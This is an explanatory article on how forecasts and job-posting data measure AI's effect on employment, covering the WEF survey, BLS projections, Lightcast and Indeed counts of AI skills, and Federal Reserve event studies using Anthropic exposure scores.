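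For each role, the survey recorded the current share of a company's workforce in that role and how much the company expected that share to change by 2027. The analysts added up the expected changes across companies and divided them by the sum of the current shares. Suppose two companies each have 10% of their staff working as bank tellers. One expects to cut that share by four points and the other expects to raise it by one. The two current shares add up to 20 points, so the expected decline is 20%, the expected growth is 5% and the net change is −15%.

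This method seems to add up percentages of each workforce, not numbers of people. If so, a company with 1,000 staff would affect a role's growth rate as much as one with 100,000 when the role made up the same share of both workforces.

The analysts then applied these rates to ILO counts of workers in each role. The counts covered 820 million workers in countries with data, but the analysts excluded 147 million in industries with too few survey responses and kept 673 million. Each surveyed employee therefore stood for about 60 workers. The World Economic Forum warned that its conclusions for this group were not comprehensive, since the 673 million were only about a fifth of the world's 3.3 billion workers.

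The headline figures follow from that base:

- Jobs created: 69 million ÷ 673 million = 10.2%
- Jobs lost: 83 million ÷ 673 million = 12.3%
- Net change: 69 million − 83 million = −14 million, or −2%
- Total change, which the report calls churn: 69 million + 83 million = 152 million, or 23%

The organisation's press release, reprinted in CICA's *Future of Jobs Report 2023*, led with the 23% and described it as the share of jobs "expected to change". Nearly half of that 23% is new jobs, but a reader could easily mistake the whole figure for the share at risk.

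The net figure is much less certain than the two gross figures. If employers had expected to create 10% more jobs and eliminate 10% fewer, the net loss of 14 million would have become a gain of about 1 million. Executives forecasting five years ahead in a questionnaire could easily be wrong by that much. In the 2020 edition of the survey, employers expected machines to do 47% of business tasks by 2025. By the 2023 edition, the share had risen by only one point, to 34%, and employers now expected 42% by 2027.

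### What employers expected from AI

The net loss of 14 million includes job changes from every cause that employers foresaw. The World Economic Forum also asked them which trends would add or remove jobs at their own organisations. Employers expected the largest net losses to come from slower economic growth, supply shortages and rising costs, and the higher cost of living. They expected new technologies, except robots, to add jobs on balance.

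The World Economic Forum reported that 50% of organisations expected AI to lead to job growth and 25% expected it to lead to job losses. These are percentages of organisations, not jobs, so they can't show how many jobs AI would add or remove.

Technology does play a part in the gross losses. Employers expected to need 25 to 35% fewer cashiers, data-entry clerks, bookkeepers and secretaries, mainly because of digitalisation and automation, and the World Economic Forum estimated that this could remove 26 million jobs. But online banking and self-service tills also replace clerks, and the report does not separate their effect from that of AI. The 26 million is also hard to reconcile with the report's statement that data-entry clerks, secretaries and bookkeepers account for more than half of all expected job destruction. If that means half of the 83 million gross losses, it would be over 41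 million jobs.

The World Economic Forum collected the survey answers in late 2022 and early 2023, so some executives may have answered before ChatGPT came out, and the rest had known it for a few months at most. Their expectations about "AI" were probably based more on earlier uses, such as predicting sales or detecting fraud, than on ChatGPT.

### One million AI specialists

The same survey produced the best-known forecast of AI jobs. Employers expected the number of AI and machine learning specialists to grow by 40% by 2027, faster than any other role. The World Economic Forum estimated that this growth would add 1 million jobs.

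If one million new jobs amounts to 40% growth, there were already about 2.5 million of these specialists, at least in the countries and industries covered. Growth of 40% over five years is about 7% a year. One million jobs is 1.4% of the 69 million that employers expected to create. They expected three times as many new jobs for agricultural workers, especially equipment operators, and twice as many for heavy truck and bus drivers, because those occupations were already much larger.

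The 1 million is a net increase in one occupation. It leaves out nurses, designers and accountants who start using AI in their existing jobs, and construction workers who build data centres.

### How official statisticians included AI

Every year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects American employment by occupation for the following decade. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) explains how the bureau's staff handled AI in the projections for 2023 to 2033, which they based on information available in June 2024.

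The Bureau treats AI like any other technology. Its models start from past data, which already reflect the effects of established technologies. For a new one, staff adjust the model only if their research gives them a clear expectation of how it will affect employment. They judged many possible effects of generative AI too uncertain to include, but made adjustments for some occupations. The results for four occupations that the authors discuss vary widely:

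| Occupation | Employment in 2023 | Projected for 2033 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,692,100 | 1,995,700 | +17.9% |
| Lawyers | 859,000 | 903,300 | +5.2% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 366,200 | 370,500 | +1.2% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 345,200 | 330,000 | −4.4% |
| All occupations | 167.8 million | 174.6 million | +4.0% |

Claims adjusters inspect damaged property and estimate what an insurer should pay. Drones can already photograph a roof, and the Bureau expected AI to estimate the payout from the pictures, so insurers would need fewer adjusters. Paralegals do much of the document review that language models can speed up. Lawyers do some of it too, but the Bureau expected they would still have to check the output for errors and advise clients in person. Lower costs might also bring law firms more business.

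The Bureau acknowledged that AI was well suited to software developers' work. But it expected cheaper software to increase demand, and it expected companies to need developers to build and maintain AI systems. It found no clear evidence that higher productivity would outweigh this demand.

Estimates of exposure to AI can diverge widely from employment projections, as they did for legal work. Machovec and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal tasks, the same figure that Goldman Sachs published for legal occupations. The Bureau still projected more lawyers and slightly more paralegals, because it also considered demand, the need for human checking and the speed of adoption.

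These projections cover net employment from all causes, and the Bureau did not publish a separate figure for AI. Paralegal employment is projected to grow 2.8 percentage points less than employment across all occupations, but demand for legal services also affects that gap, so it is not due to AI alone. Projected growth for lawyers was slower than in the previous two rounds, which the authors attribute to modest productivity gains at a time of strong demand.

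### Why the Bureau assumed gradual change

Machovec and colleagues expect gradual effects because new technologies have usually displaced jobs more slowly than technologists predicted. Employers have to work out how to use a new tool, pay for it and satisfy regulators. Machovec and colleagues also say that the Bureau's methods cannot capture extremely rapid technological change, so the projections assume that technology will advance at its past pace. The small projected declines are partly a result of this assumption, and are not independent evidence that AI will have small effects.

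One precedent is self-driving lorries, which many people in the 2010s expected to replace truck drivers. The Bureau made no adjustment because it considered the effects too uncertain. The number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

In the other precedent, digital cameras were replacing film in the early 2000s, and the Bureau adjusted its model to project a 23.6% fall in employment among photographic process workers between 2004 and 2014. Employment fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800, which was almost three times the projected decline. Two examples can't establish how often the Bureau is right, but this one shows that it can underestimate a technology's effect even when it has adjusted for it.

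The Bureau was also more cautious than the employers in the World Economic Forum's survey. It expected AI to mainly affect occupations such as customer service representatives, whose employment it projected to fall by 5.0% in ten years. The surveyed companies expected to need at least 25% fewer clerks and secretaries in five years. The two forecasts cover different occupations and countries, but they also rest on different assumptions about how fast employers can change the way they work.

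### The forecasts compared

Goldman Sachs's 7% is the table's only estimate of how many jobs AI itself would replace, and its economists offered it as an illustration.

| Source | Figure | Unit | Horizon | Region | Gross or net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | 80% and 19% | Workers in occupations with a beta of at least 10% and at least 50% | None | United States | Neither |
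| Hatzius and colleagues | 300 million | Full-time equivalents of work that AI could automate | None | World | Neither |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 7% | Jobs that AI would probably replace | Ten years, starting once about half of businesses use generative AI | United States | Gross loss |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues | 40% | Workers in occupations with above-median exposure | None | World | Neither |
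| World Economic Forum | 69 million created, 83 million lost | Jobs, from all causes | 2023–2027 | Countries and industries with 673 million workers | Gross; the net change is −14 million |
| World Economic Forum | 1 million | Additional AI and machine learning specialists | 2023–2027 | Same | Net, within one occupation |
| Machovec and colleagues | From −4.4% (claims adjusters) to +17.9% (software developers) | Employment in four selected occupations, from all causes | 2023–2033 | United States | Net |

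## Counting AI jobs in job postings

In the best-known count, the share of American job postings that listed an AI skill fell to 1.4% in 2023, even as ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI, then rose to 1.8% in 2024. Postings that mentioned generative AI more than quadrupled in 2024 but were still about one in 450 of all postings.

The World Economic Forum's forecast of a million more AI specialists covered a single occupation. AI skills appear in many occupations and industries, so researchers look for them in the text of job postings. O'Kane (2024), in *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*, calls this the "basket-of-skills" approach. O'Kane directs research at Lightcast, which collects most of the postings used in these studies.

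### How to make a count

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a list of AI skills.
2. Search each advertisement for them.
3. Remove copies of the same advertisement.
4. Divide the number of AI postings by the number of all postings.

The result can differ several-fold depending on which list of AI skills is used. Paul Mohnen and David Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta used a Lightcast category of 173 skills, ranging from general terms such as "artificial intelligence" to ChatGPT and the programming package PyTorch. Seven months later, their colleagues Galeano, Hodge and Ruder (2025) used 349 skills in *By Degree(s)*. They took 294 from two Lightcast categories and picked the other 55 by hand, including pattern recognition and Apache Spark, a program for processing large datasets.

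On the short list, AI's share of postings rose tenfold, from 0.16% in 2010 to 1.62% in January to August 2024. On the long list, it rose about three and a half times, from about 0.5% in 2010 to 1.7% for the whole of 2024. The lists differ mainly in their 2010 figures, probably because the longer one contains more of the older techniques that employers were already asking for then.

Searching job postings for AI terms picks up mentions that have little to do with the job. A company that sells AI software may describe itself as an AI company in an advertisement for a receptionist. O'Kane warns that simple keyword searches produce false matches, and that employers may add AI terms because they are fashionable. Some researchers therefore sort the terms into generic and specific ones and require at least one specific term. This stricter rule lowers the count, probably most in years when AI is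 widely discussed. The best-known series uses a looser rule that requires only one skill from Lightcast's list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026).

The same advertisement can appear on several websites, and these copies can distort the share of postings that involve AI. Suppose employers advertise 1,000 jobs, of which 20 involve AI. If each AI advertisement appears three times and every other one twice, a count that includes copies has 60 AI postings among 2,020, or about 3% instead of 2%. Removing copies corrects this, but only if the provider can recognise two differently formatted advertisements as the same one.

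AI's share of job postings also depends on how many other jobs employers advertise online. Estimates cited by the Atlanta Fed suggest that 60 to 70% of vacancies appear online. Technology companies nearly always advertise there, but shops may not. If more shops advertised online, AI's share of postings would fall even if demand for AI skills stayed the same.

Indeed's tracker differs from the Lightcast counts at several of these steps. It covers one website, and its keywords include "data science", a field that employed many people before ChatGPT. The share of postings it counted as AI-related peaked at 3.3% in March 2022, while the Lightcast figure for that year was about 2%. The two sources also rank countries differently. In August 2023, Indeed Hiring Lab found AI terms in 3.8% of Spanish postings and 1.7% of American ones. In Lightcast's figures for the year, the United States (1.6%)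 was ahead of Spain (1.4%).

### The American series and its revisions

The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), includes Lightcast's annual figures. In the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (Stanford HAI, 2024), the AI share of US job postings falls from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Kariuki, 2025) gives a lower figure for 2023, 1.4%, and 1.8% for 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) gives 2.6% for 2025.

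The figure for 2023 dropped by 0.2 percentage points from one edition to the next, which is half the rise from 2023 to 2024. The 2022 figure has changed more. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that the 2025 share was 55% higher than in 2024 and 72% higher than in 2022. Dividing the 2025 share by 1.55 and 1.72 gives the 2024 and 2022 figures in the last row of the table.

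| Source | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI's *The Economy* (2023 edition) | 1.7% | 1.9% | – | – | – |
| Stanford HAI (2024 edition) | – | 2.0% | 1.6% | – | – |
| Kariuki (2025 edition) | – | – | 1.4% | 1.8% | – |
| Stanford HAI (2026 edition) | – | – | – | – | 2.6% |
| Worked back from Lightcast's growth rates | – | about 1.5% | – | 1.6–1.7% | 2.5–2.6% |

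Demand for AI skills appears to have either fallen or risen between 2022 and 2024, depending on which figures the reader combines. The 2024 edition gives a share of 2.0% for 2022, and the 2025 edition gives a lower share of 1.8% for 2024. However, Lightcast's later growth rates imply that the 2024 share was about 11% above that of 2022.

Changes to the skill list are part of the reason. Lightcast changed its list and method for the 2024 edition. According to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it added 24 skills for the 2026 edition and a new group for "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Employers hardly used such terms before 2024, so adding them raises the latest figures but barely changes the older ones, which makes growth look steeper.

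But adding skills can only increase the number of postings counted as AI jobs, so it cannot explain why the shares for 2022 and 2023 were revised down. Lightcast must also have removed skills, read the advertisements more strictly or included more postings in the total. Stanford HAI attributes the differences to "data updates and revisions" and says that year-to-year trends have stayed consistent. The safest practice is to compare years only within one edition.

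The number of AI postings in 2024 is less disputed. The state figures in the 2025 edition add up to about 659,000, and Galeano and colleagues counted nearly 628,000 using their own list. Both counts are consistent with a total of about 37 million job postings.

### Why the share fell in 2023

Lightcast suggests that AI job postings fell because large employers of AI staff, including Amazon, Deloitte, Capital One, Randstad and Elevance Health, advertised fewer jobs. Stanford HAI presents this explanation as speculation. Some companies also changed the mix of jobs they advertised. Amazon posted proportionally more jobs for delivery drivers and packers, and fewer for software developers and data scientists. Hatton also calls this "one potential explanation" in the Lightcast newsletter *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?*

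The figures by industry give this explanation some support. The AI share of retail postings fell from 1.06% to 0.48%, the steepest drop of any sector. In the information sector, which includes software publishers, the share slipped only from 4.81% to 4.63%. Retail's share then doubled in 2024, from 0.57% to 1.16% in the next edition's figures. If Lightcast classes Amazon as a retailer, one company's hiring plans could account for much of both swings.

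A few employers probably don't explain the whole decline, because the share fell in most of the countries that Lightcast covers and in nearly every American sector except education and public administration. Data from Indeed Hiring Lab point to a wider slump in technology hiring. By August 2023, postings for software developers were 65% below their early-2022 peak, and postings for mathematical jobs, which include data scientists, were down 56%. These occupations are the most likely to ask for AI skills, so AI's share of all postings would have fallen even if each remaining employer had wanted those skills as often as before.

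The timing is also evidence against ChatGPT as the cause. The AI share of job postings on Indeed had already been falling for eight months when ChatGPT came out. The share reached its low of 1.64% in June 2023.

### The rebound of 2024

Technology hiring did not recover, but the employers who were still advertising asked for AI skills more often. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Indeed Hiring Lab found, software development postings fell by another 11%, while the proportion that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 22%. Multiplying the two changes gives the change in the number of AI-related software postings:

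0.89 × 22/19 = 1.03

The number of AI job postings grew by only about 3% in eight months. Their share of software job postings rose almost entirely because postings for other software jobs disappeared.

The growth was broader over 2024 as a whole. Kariuki reports that AI postings rose from 5.2% to 9.3% of advertisements in the information sector, from 4.0% to 5.3% in professional, scientific and technical services, and from 2.9% to 3.8% in manufacturing. The share fell only in public administration, after a sharp rise the year before. The 2026 edition revises the information sector's 2024 figure from 9.3% down to 7.8%, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

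AI skills remained most common in postings for computing jobs. Galeano and colleagues found them in 12.3% of postings for computer and mathematical jobs in 2024, and in no more than 3.2% for any other broad occupational group. Employers asked for them in 4.7% of postings that required a bachelor's degree, but in only 0.5% of those that required a high-school diploma. The share rose fastest in postings that required a two-year associate degree, from 0.8% to 1.4% in one year, mostly because of computing jobs.

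Data on narrower occupations show demand for AI skills spreading from a low base. By 2024, AI postings made up at least 1% of advertisements in nearly a quarter of all occupations, according to the Atlanta Fed. Technical writers, proofreaders and editors were among those that had newly reached that share. A publisher that advertises for an editor who can use AI may want fewer editors than before, and a count of AI postings would not show this.

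Most other countries also recovered, but many less strongly. Lightcast's *Quantifying AI* (2025) puts the growth in demand for AI skills at 20% in the United States, 4% in Canada and 2% in the United Kingdom. Singapore had the highest share of AI job postings in 2024, at about 3.2%. France, Germany and Australia were at 1.1% or 1.2%.

### A record share with fewer postings

Indeed's AI share reached its record of 4.2% at the end of 2025 with fewer AI postings than in 2022, as the first section described. A worked example shows how much the fall in other postings contributed. Since February 2020, AI postings had grown by 134% and all postings by 6%, so the share at the start was:

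4.2% × 1.06 / 2.34 = 1.9%

If Indeed carried 100,000 American postings in February 2020, about 1,900 of them mentioned AI. By March 2022 the number of AI postings had "almost tripled", shown in the table as 5,500. Dividing 5,500 by that month's AI share of 3.3% gives a total of about 167,000 postings.

| Month | All postings | AI postings | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 100,000 | 1,900 | 1.9% |
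| March 2022 | about 167,000 | about 5,500 | 3.3% |
| December 2025 | 106,000 | 4,450 | 4.2% |

From March 2022 to December 2025, AI postings fell by about 19% while all postings fell by about 37%, so the AI share of postings rose by 27%. If the total had stayed at its March 2022 level, the 4,450 AI postings in December 2025 would have made up only 2.7% of it.

The 5,500 figure is approximate, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If AI postings fell while their share of all postings rose from 3.3% to 4.2%, total postings must have fallen by more than 21%.

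Demand did recover, starting in late 2023 according to Hiring Lab. From then on, the number of AI postings rose while total postings kept falling, and both changes raised AI's share of the total.

### Generative AI postings

Counts of AI postings combine jobs involving newer skills with machine learning jobs that companies had advertised for years. Indeed also searches for terms such as "Generative AI", "Large Language Models" and "Chat GPT" to isolate the newer skills. Indeed Hiring Lab found these terms in 3 of every 100,000 American postings in January 2023 and in 110 of every 100,000 at the end of February 2024, a rise of about 37-fold.

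The growth rate is so high because the share of postings mentioning generative AI started at almost zero. At the end of those 14 months it was still only 0.11%, and by January 2025 it had reached about 0.3%.

Lightcast's data show a similar rise. Kariuki reports that the number of American postings naming "generative artificial intelligence" as a skill grew from 15,741 in 2023 to 66,635 in 2024. Postings naming large language models grew from 4,956 to 19,562. The two counts overlap because one posting can list several skills. The share of postings naming any of Lightcast's generative AI skills rose from 0.05% in 2023 to 0.22% in 2024.

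About 10% of AI job postings in 2024 asked for generative AI (66,635 of 659,000). An AI Index chart showing the "share of generative AI skills in AI job postings" gives 60% for generative AI that year, which could easily be misread as the share of AI postings that asked for it. The 60% seems to be the share of all generative AI skill mentions that were for "generative AI" itself, since the percentages in the previous year's version of the chart add up to 100.

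Generative AI cannot account for the whole 2024 rebound either. AI's share of all postings rose by about 0.4 percentage points, while the generative AI group's share rose by 0.17 points, less than half as much. Some of the postings in that group would have counted as AI postings anyway because they also asked for machine learning.

### What became of the prompt engineer

In 2023, news stories often presented "prompt engineer" as a new occupation for people skilled at wording instructions to a chatbot. The 2025 AI Index charts Lightcast's counts of job postings that ask for this skill. The chart needs careful reading, but its labels appear to show that postings asking for prompt engineering rose from 3,047 in 2023 to 5,664 in 2024, while those asking for ChatGPT rose from 1,393 to 6,263.

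The two labels seem to be swapped. The 2024 edition gave 2023 totals of 1,299 postings for prompt engineering and 2,841 for ChatGPT. Lightcast, which supplied the data, says demand for prompt engineering rose from 1,400 postings to nearly 6,300. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition puts prompt engineering at 6,152 postings in 2024, close to the 6,263.

With the labels corrected, postings that asked for prompt engineering more than quadrupled in 2024, but they still made up only about one in 5,900 American postings and less than 1% of AI postings. Even these figures overstate the number of openings for prompt engineers, because Lightcast counts skills rather than job titles. The total includes, for example, an ad for a marketing manager who can write good prompts.

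The skill kept spreading after the excitement faded, reaching 22,227 postings in 2025. Employers seem to have added it to other jobs more than they created a separate occupation for it, though a count of skills cannot prove this.

### Building AI, using it or mentioning it

An AI posting may be for someone who builds AI or for someone who uses it. O'Kane gives the examples of a software engineer who builds a machine learning model and a curriculum writer who uses ChatGPT to help with copy-editing. Both count equally, but only the engineer resembles the AI specialists in the World Economic Forum's forecast, so a rise in AI postings cannot confirm that forecast.

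Programming skills offer a rough way to separate the two groups. Python is the most common programming language for building AI systems, and the AI Index gives the number of AI postings that ask for it. Dividing by the total for each year, worked out from the state figures, gives the following:

| Year | AI postings | Of which ask for Python | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 461,000 | 152,201 | 33% |
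| 2024 | about 659,000 | 199,213 | 30% |
| 2025 | about 995,000 | 258,674 | 26% |

By this measure, at least two-thirds of AI postings may have been for people who would not program AI systems, and that share was growing. The measure is crude because some engineers work in other languages, some analysts use Python without building AI, and each row comes from a different edition with a different skill list. But the result fits Indeed's data for August 2023, when mathematical and software jobs together made up only 31% of AI postings.

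Some advertisements that mention AI may be for jobs that involve neither building nor using it. The job site Indeed could not tell how the worker would use AI in roughly a quarter of the postings that mentioned it. The number of jobs that require AI skills could therefore be well below the headline count. Vague wording doesn't prove that a job involves no AI, though, since many advertisements are vague about everything.

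Management consulting is the clearest example of generative AI postings spreading beyond the people who build the technology. In January 2024, management consultants accounted for 0.2% of Indeed's generative AI postings, compared with 6.9% for machine learning engineers and 5.7% for data scientists. A year later, management consultants accounted for 12.4%, more than any other job title, and a quarter of all management consultant postings mentioned generative AI.

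Indeed Hiring Lab interprets this as growing demand from businesses for help using AI, but traces the rise to a small number of large employers. The share of all postings that mention generative AI rose by 170% over the year, so if the total number of postings stayed the same, there were about 270 such postings in January 2025 for every 100 a year earlier. Postings for consultants rose from fewer than 1 of the 100 to about 33 of the 270. A few firms therefore produced roughly a fifth of the increase. The count would also have risen if one of them had only added a standard paragraph about AI to all its advertisements.

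### Postings with little intent to hire

AI has also made job advertisements easier to write, which weakens the link between postings and hiring. *More, but Worse*, an early draft of a study by Emma Wiles and John Horton (2024), describes an experiment that tested this on a large online marketplace for remote work such as programming, design and copy-editing. Between 7 June and 20 July 2023, the marketplace randomly divided 181,962 newly registered employers into two groups. Employers in one group could describe a job in a sentence or two and have a language model draft the advertisement, while the others wrote their own.

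About 75% of the employers who had the option used it, and most of those published the draft without changing it, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. The offer made employers 19% more likely to post a job and cut the time they spent writing by 44%. But the resulting posts were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, and the two effects cancel out:

1.19 × 0.85 = 1.01

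When AI drafted their job posts, employers advertised almost a fifth more jobs but hired no more people. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, attribute this partly to employers who were less serious about hiring and would not otherwise have posted. The drafts were also more generic. An employer who might have asked for a programmer with four years' experience of Python instead asked for an experienced engineer, which made it harder for suitable people to recognise the job. The time jobseekers wasted on each post was worth six times as much as the time employers saved.

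Before employers could use AI to write job postings, a long and detailed posting showed that the employer had put effort into it. Applicants can no longer rely on this, and neither can researchers who treat each posting as a sign of demand.

The experiment covered employers new to one marketplace, where many jobs are short projects. Companies that need a manager's approval to advertise a permanent job may behave differently. The study also examined job postings written by AI, not those asking for AI skills, so it doesn't show that employers seeking AI skills are less serious about hiring than others. If employers everywhere posted more jobs they didn't intend to fill, the count of postings asking for AI skills would be too high, but their share of all postings would change only if employers seeking those skills did this more or less often than others. Generic AI-written drafts could even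 lower the count by omitting specific skills.

### The 28% pay premium

By one widely repeated figure, postings that ask for AI skills offer 28% more pay than postings that don't. But the two sets of postings are for very different jobs. AI postings are much more common in computing and in jobs that require a degree, both of which usually pay well with or without AI, so the gap is not simply the reward for learning about AI.

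Postings that mention AI skills can offer higher average pay just because more of them are in higher-paid occupations. Suppose employers advertise 900 office jobs at $50,000 and 100 software jobs at $80,000. AI skills appear in 1% of the office postings and 12% of the software postings, and don't affect pay in either occupation. The 21 AI postings then offer an average of about $67,100, which is 27% more than the average of about $52,700 for the other 979.

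This example shows that a gap of about 28% could arise from the mix of jobs alone. Its salaries are invented, so it doesn't show that the real premium is zero. A fair test would compare advertisements for the same job title, level of experience and city, preferably from the same employer. Otherwise the gap could also arise because richer companies both pay more and adopt AI sooner.

Advertised salaries are a weak basis for such a test anyway. Liu and Webber warned that Lightcast's pay data are poor, and an advertised salary is only an offer. Until a comparison of similar jobs supports the 28% figure, it is safer to read it as a description of which jobs ask for AI skills than as an estimate of what a worker would gain by learning them.

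## Testing whether employers advertised fewer jobs that AI can do

After 2022, American employers cut job postings more for the occupations most exposed to AI than for other occupations. Economists at two branches of the Federal Reserve studied this fall using Lightcast's postings and exposure scores from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The New York Fed economists found that the fall began before ChatGPT and that AI was not the main reason hiring slowed, but the Dallas Fed economists found strong evidence that AI had reduced demand for work it can automate.

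To find out whether demand fell for work that AI can do, researchers have to compare all the postings for that work with all the postings for other work. The counts of AI postings in the previous section don't measure lost demand.

### How an event study works

Audoly and colleagues at the New York Fed divided occupations into two groups, with high and low exposure to AI, and compared their job postings in each quarter from 2018 to 2025. They used the third quarter of 2022 as the baseline because it was the last before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

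The usual equation for this kind of comparison is:

log(postings) = occupation effect + quarter effect + gap × exposed + error

The variable "exposed" is 1 for occupations in the high-exposure group and 0 for the rest. The occupation effect accounts for lasting differences between occupations, such as employers always advertising for more nurses than translators. The quarter effect accounts for changes shared by all occupations, such as those caused by a recession. The gap, which has a separate value for each quarter, measures how far postings for exposed occupations have moved relative to the others. It is set to zero in the third quarter of 2022.

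Here is an invented example:

| Quarter | Exposed postings | Other postings | Exposed ÷ other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022 | 120,000 | 210,000 | 0.571 |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 0.500 |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 70,000 | 160,000 | 0.4375 |

After ChatGPT's release, postings for jobs that AI can do fell by 30%, and other postings fell by 20%. The ratio of the first group to the second fell by 12.5%, from 0.500 to 0.4375. An event study estimates this relative decline.

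If AI had caused the fall, Audoly and colleagues would expect the two groups to move in parallel before the release, so the gap stays near zero. At some point after the release, a gap should open and last. A gap that kept growing would fit this explanation especially well, since more employers were adopting AI each year.

The example has a lasting gap but fails the first condition, because the ratio had already fallen by 12.5% between the first and third quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. This earlier fall is called a pre-trend. Something was already reducing demand for exposed work, and its effect may have continued after the release.

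### How the comparison can mislead

Parallel trends before the release don't prove that AI caused a later gap, because another shock could have hit the same occupations around the time of the release. When the estimates are noisy, a real difference in earlier trends can also be too small to distinguish from zero.

ChatGPT's release date is also a poor marker of when AI could have changed hiring. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, point out that the release sharply raised public awareness, but the underlying models had been improving for years and kept improving afterward. Employers may also hire according to what they expect AI to do later. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, note that companies could not build ChatGPT's technology into their own systems until March 2023, and that OpenAI did not launch a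 version with security assurances for large companies until that August.

The lack of a sudden break in late 2022 is weak evidence that AI didn't reduce ads for the jobs it can do. A gap that stopped growing after 2023 is stronger evidence, because companies used AI more in 2024 and 2025.

Even a correct event study measures only how postings for exposed jobs changed relative to other postings. If employers advertise 100 exposed jobs and 100 others, then replace 10 of the exposed postings with postings for other work, exposed postings fall by 10% and the total doesn't change. But the ratio of exposed to other postings drops from 1 to 90/110, a fall of 18%. That 18% is not the share of jobs lost, or even of exposed jobs lost.

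### Measuring exposure by what people do with AI

The exposure scores described earlier rank occupations by what AI could do. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduces a measure that also accounts for what people actually use AI for. Massenkoff and McCrory work for Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude.

They began with the tasks that the O\*NET database lists for about 800 occupations, and calculated each occupation's score in four steps:

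1. Keep the tasks that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast, using the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Of these, count only tasks that appear often enough in work-related use of Claude.
3. Give a task full weight if Claude does it automatically, and half weight if people use Claude to help them do it.
4. Average the results over all the occupation's tasks, according to how much time workers spend on each.

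Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the day on tasks that Claude users have automated, 20% on tasks that those users do with Claude's help, and 40% on tasks that rarely appear in the data. The score is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50, or 50%.

Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, and data-entry keyers scored 67%. About 30% of workers were in occupations that scored zero, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. The scores were far below what is theoretically possible: in computing and mathematical occupations as a whole, Claude covered 33% of tasks, although models could in theory speed up 94%.

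This measure probably tracks displacement better than a purely theoretical one, because it gives more weight to automation. But it misses work that people do with other companies' tools, and it draws on Claude's users, who do a lot of programming. Massenkoff and McCrory also had to choose how much use counts as significant and how much more weight to give automation than assistance. They found that occupations kept almost the same ranking under many different choices.

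The usage data also pose a problem for event studies because they come from August and November 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Researchers who use the scores to study 2023 are sorting occupations by later AI use. An occupation that AI affected early, through a different tool, could end up in the low-exposure group.

### Why two Federal Reserve banks disagree

Audoly and colleagues classed occupations with an AI exposure score of at least 0.2 as highly exposed. They found that postings for these occupations had begun to fall behind the others before 2022, with no clear additional break after ChatGPT's release, and that the gap stopped widening after 2023. Because the two groups were already diverging before ChatGPT, they fail the test for parallel trends. The later levelling-off also doesn't fit a technology that gradually displaces workers.

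In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a Dallas Fed analysis published in September 2026, Dodini and Smith compared Texas job postings for occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same industry. When two occupations' exposure differed by ten percentage points, postings for the more exposed one had fallen by 5% relative to the other by the end of 2023 and by about 8% by the first quarter of 2025.

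A fall like this could come from firms exposed to AI closing, or from new firms that need fewer people. Dodini and Smith therefore followed Texas firms that advertised throughout the period. Firms whose earlier advertisements were more exposed had cut their postings by 5–6% by the middle of 2024 and by 8–9% by early 2026. These declines were about as large as those in the comparison of occupations, so new firms can't explain most of the fall.

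The two analyses differ in several ways:

| | Audoly and colleagues | Dodini and Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Region | United States | Texas, with a check on the whole country |
| Exposure | Two groups, divided at a score of 0.2 | A sliding scale, with results given for a ten-point difference |
| Industry | No industry control mentioned | Compares occupations within an industry |
| Weights | Each occupation's postings in 2019 | Not stated |
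| Before ChatGPT | Gap already opening before 2022 | Not discussed in the text |
| After 2023 | Gap stable | Gap grew from 5% to about 8% by early 2025 |

Region explains little, because Dodini and Smith got similar results for the whole country.

Controlling for industry could matter more. Technology companies employ many people in exposed occupations, and they cut hiring sharply in 2022. Without an industry control, postings for exposed occupations would fall before ChatGPT even if each company cut postings for all occupations at the same rate. Comparing jobs within an industry removes the effect of this slump and might leave a decline that starts later. But postings for exposed jobs could still fall within an industry for reasons other than AI. For example, a bank that had hired too many software developers in 2021 could cut back on them in 2023 while still advertising for tellers.

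The two teams also seem to have used different versions of Anthropic's scores. Dodini and Smith give medical records technicians a score of nearly 5%. They describe a two-point drop in exposure as almost half the average, so the average must be a little over 4%. On that scale, a ten-point difference is more than twice the average, and few occupations would reach the New York Fed's 20% cut-off. The 8% is therefore a comparison of very exposed occupations with barely exposed ones.

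A cut-off also treats all occupations above it alike. If the losses after 2023 were concentrated in the few most exposed occupations, a sliding scale would detect them more easily than a comparison of two broad groups. But Audoly and colleagues found similar results with other cut-offs, which makes this explanation less likely. Weighting occupations by their number of postings could also make losses harder to detect, because large occupations dominate the result and a steep fall in a small one, such as web design, barely changes it.

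The most important difference is in the years before ChatGPT. If the gap was already widening within industries in 2021 and 2022, some of Dodini and Smith's 5% would continue an older trend. Extending their within-industry comparison back to 2018 would test this, and their case for AI would be much stronger if it showed no such widening.

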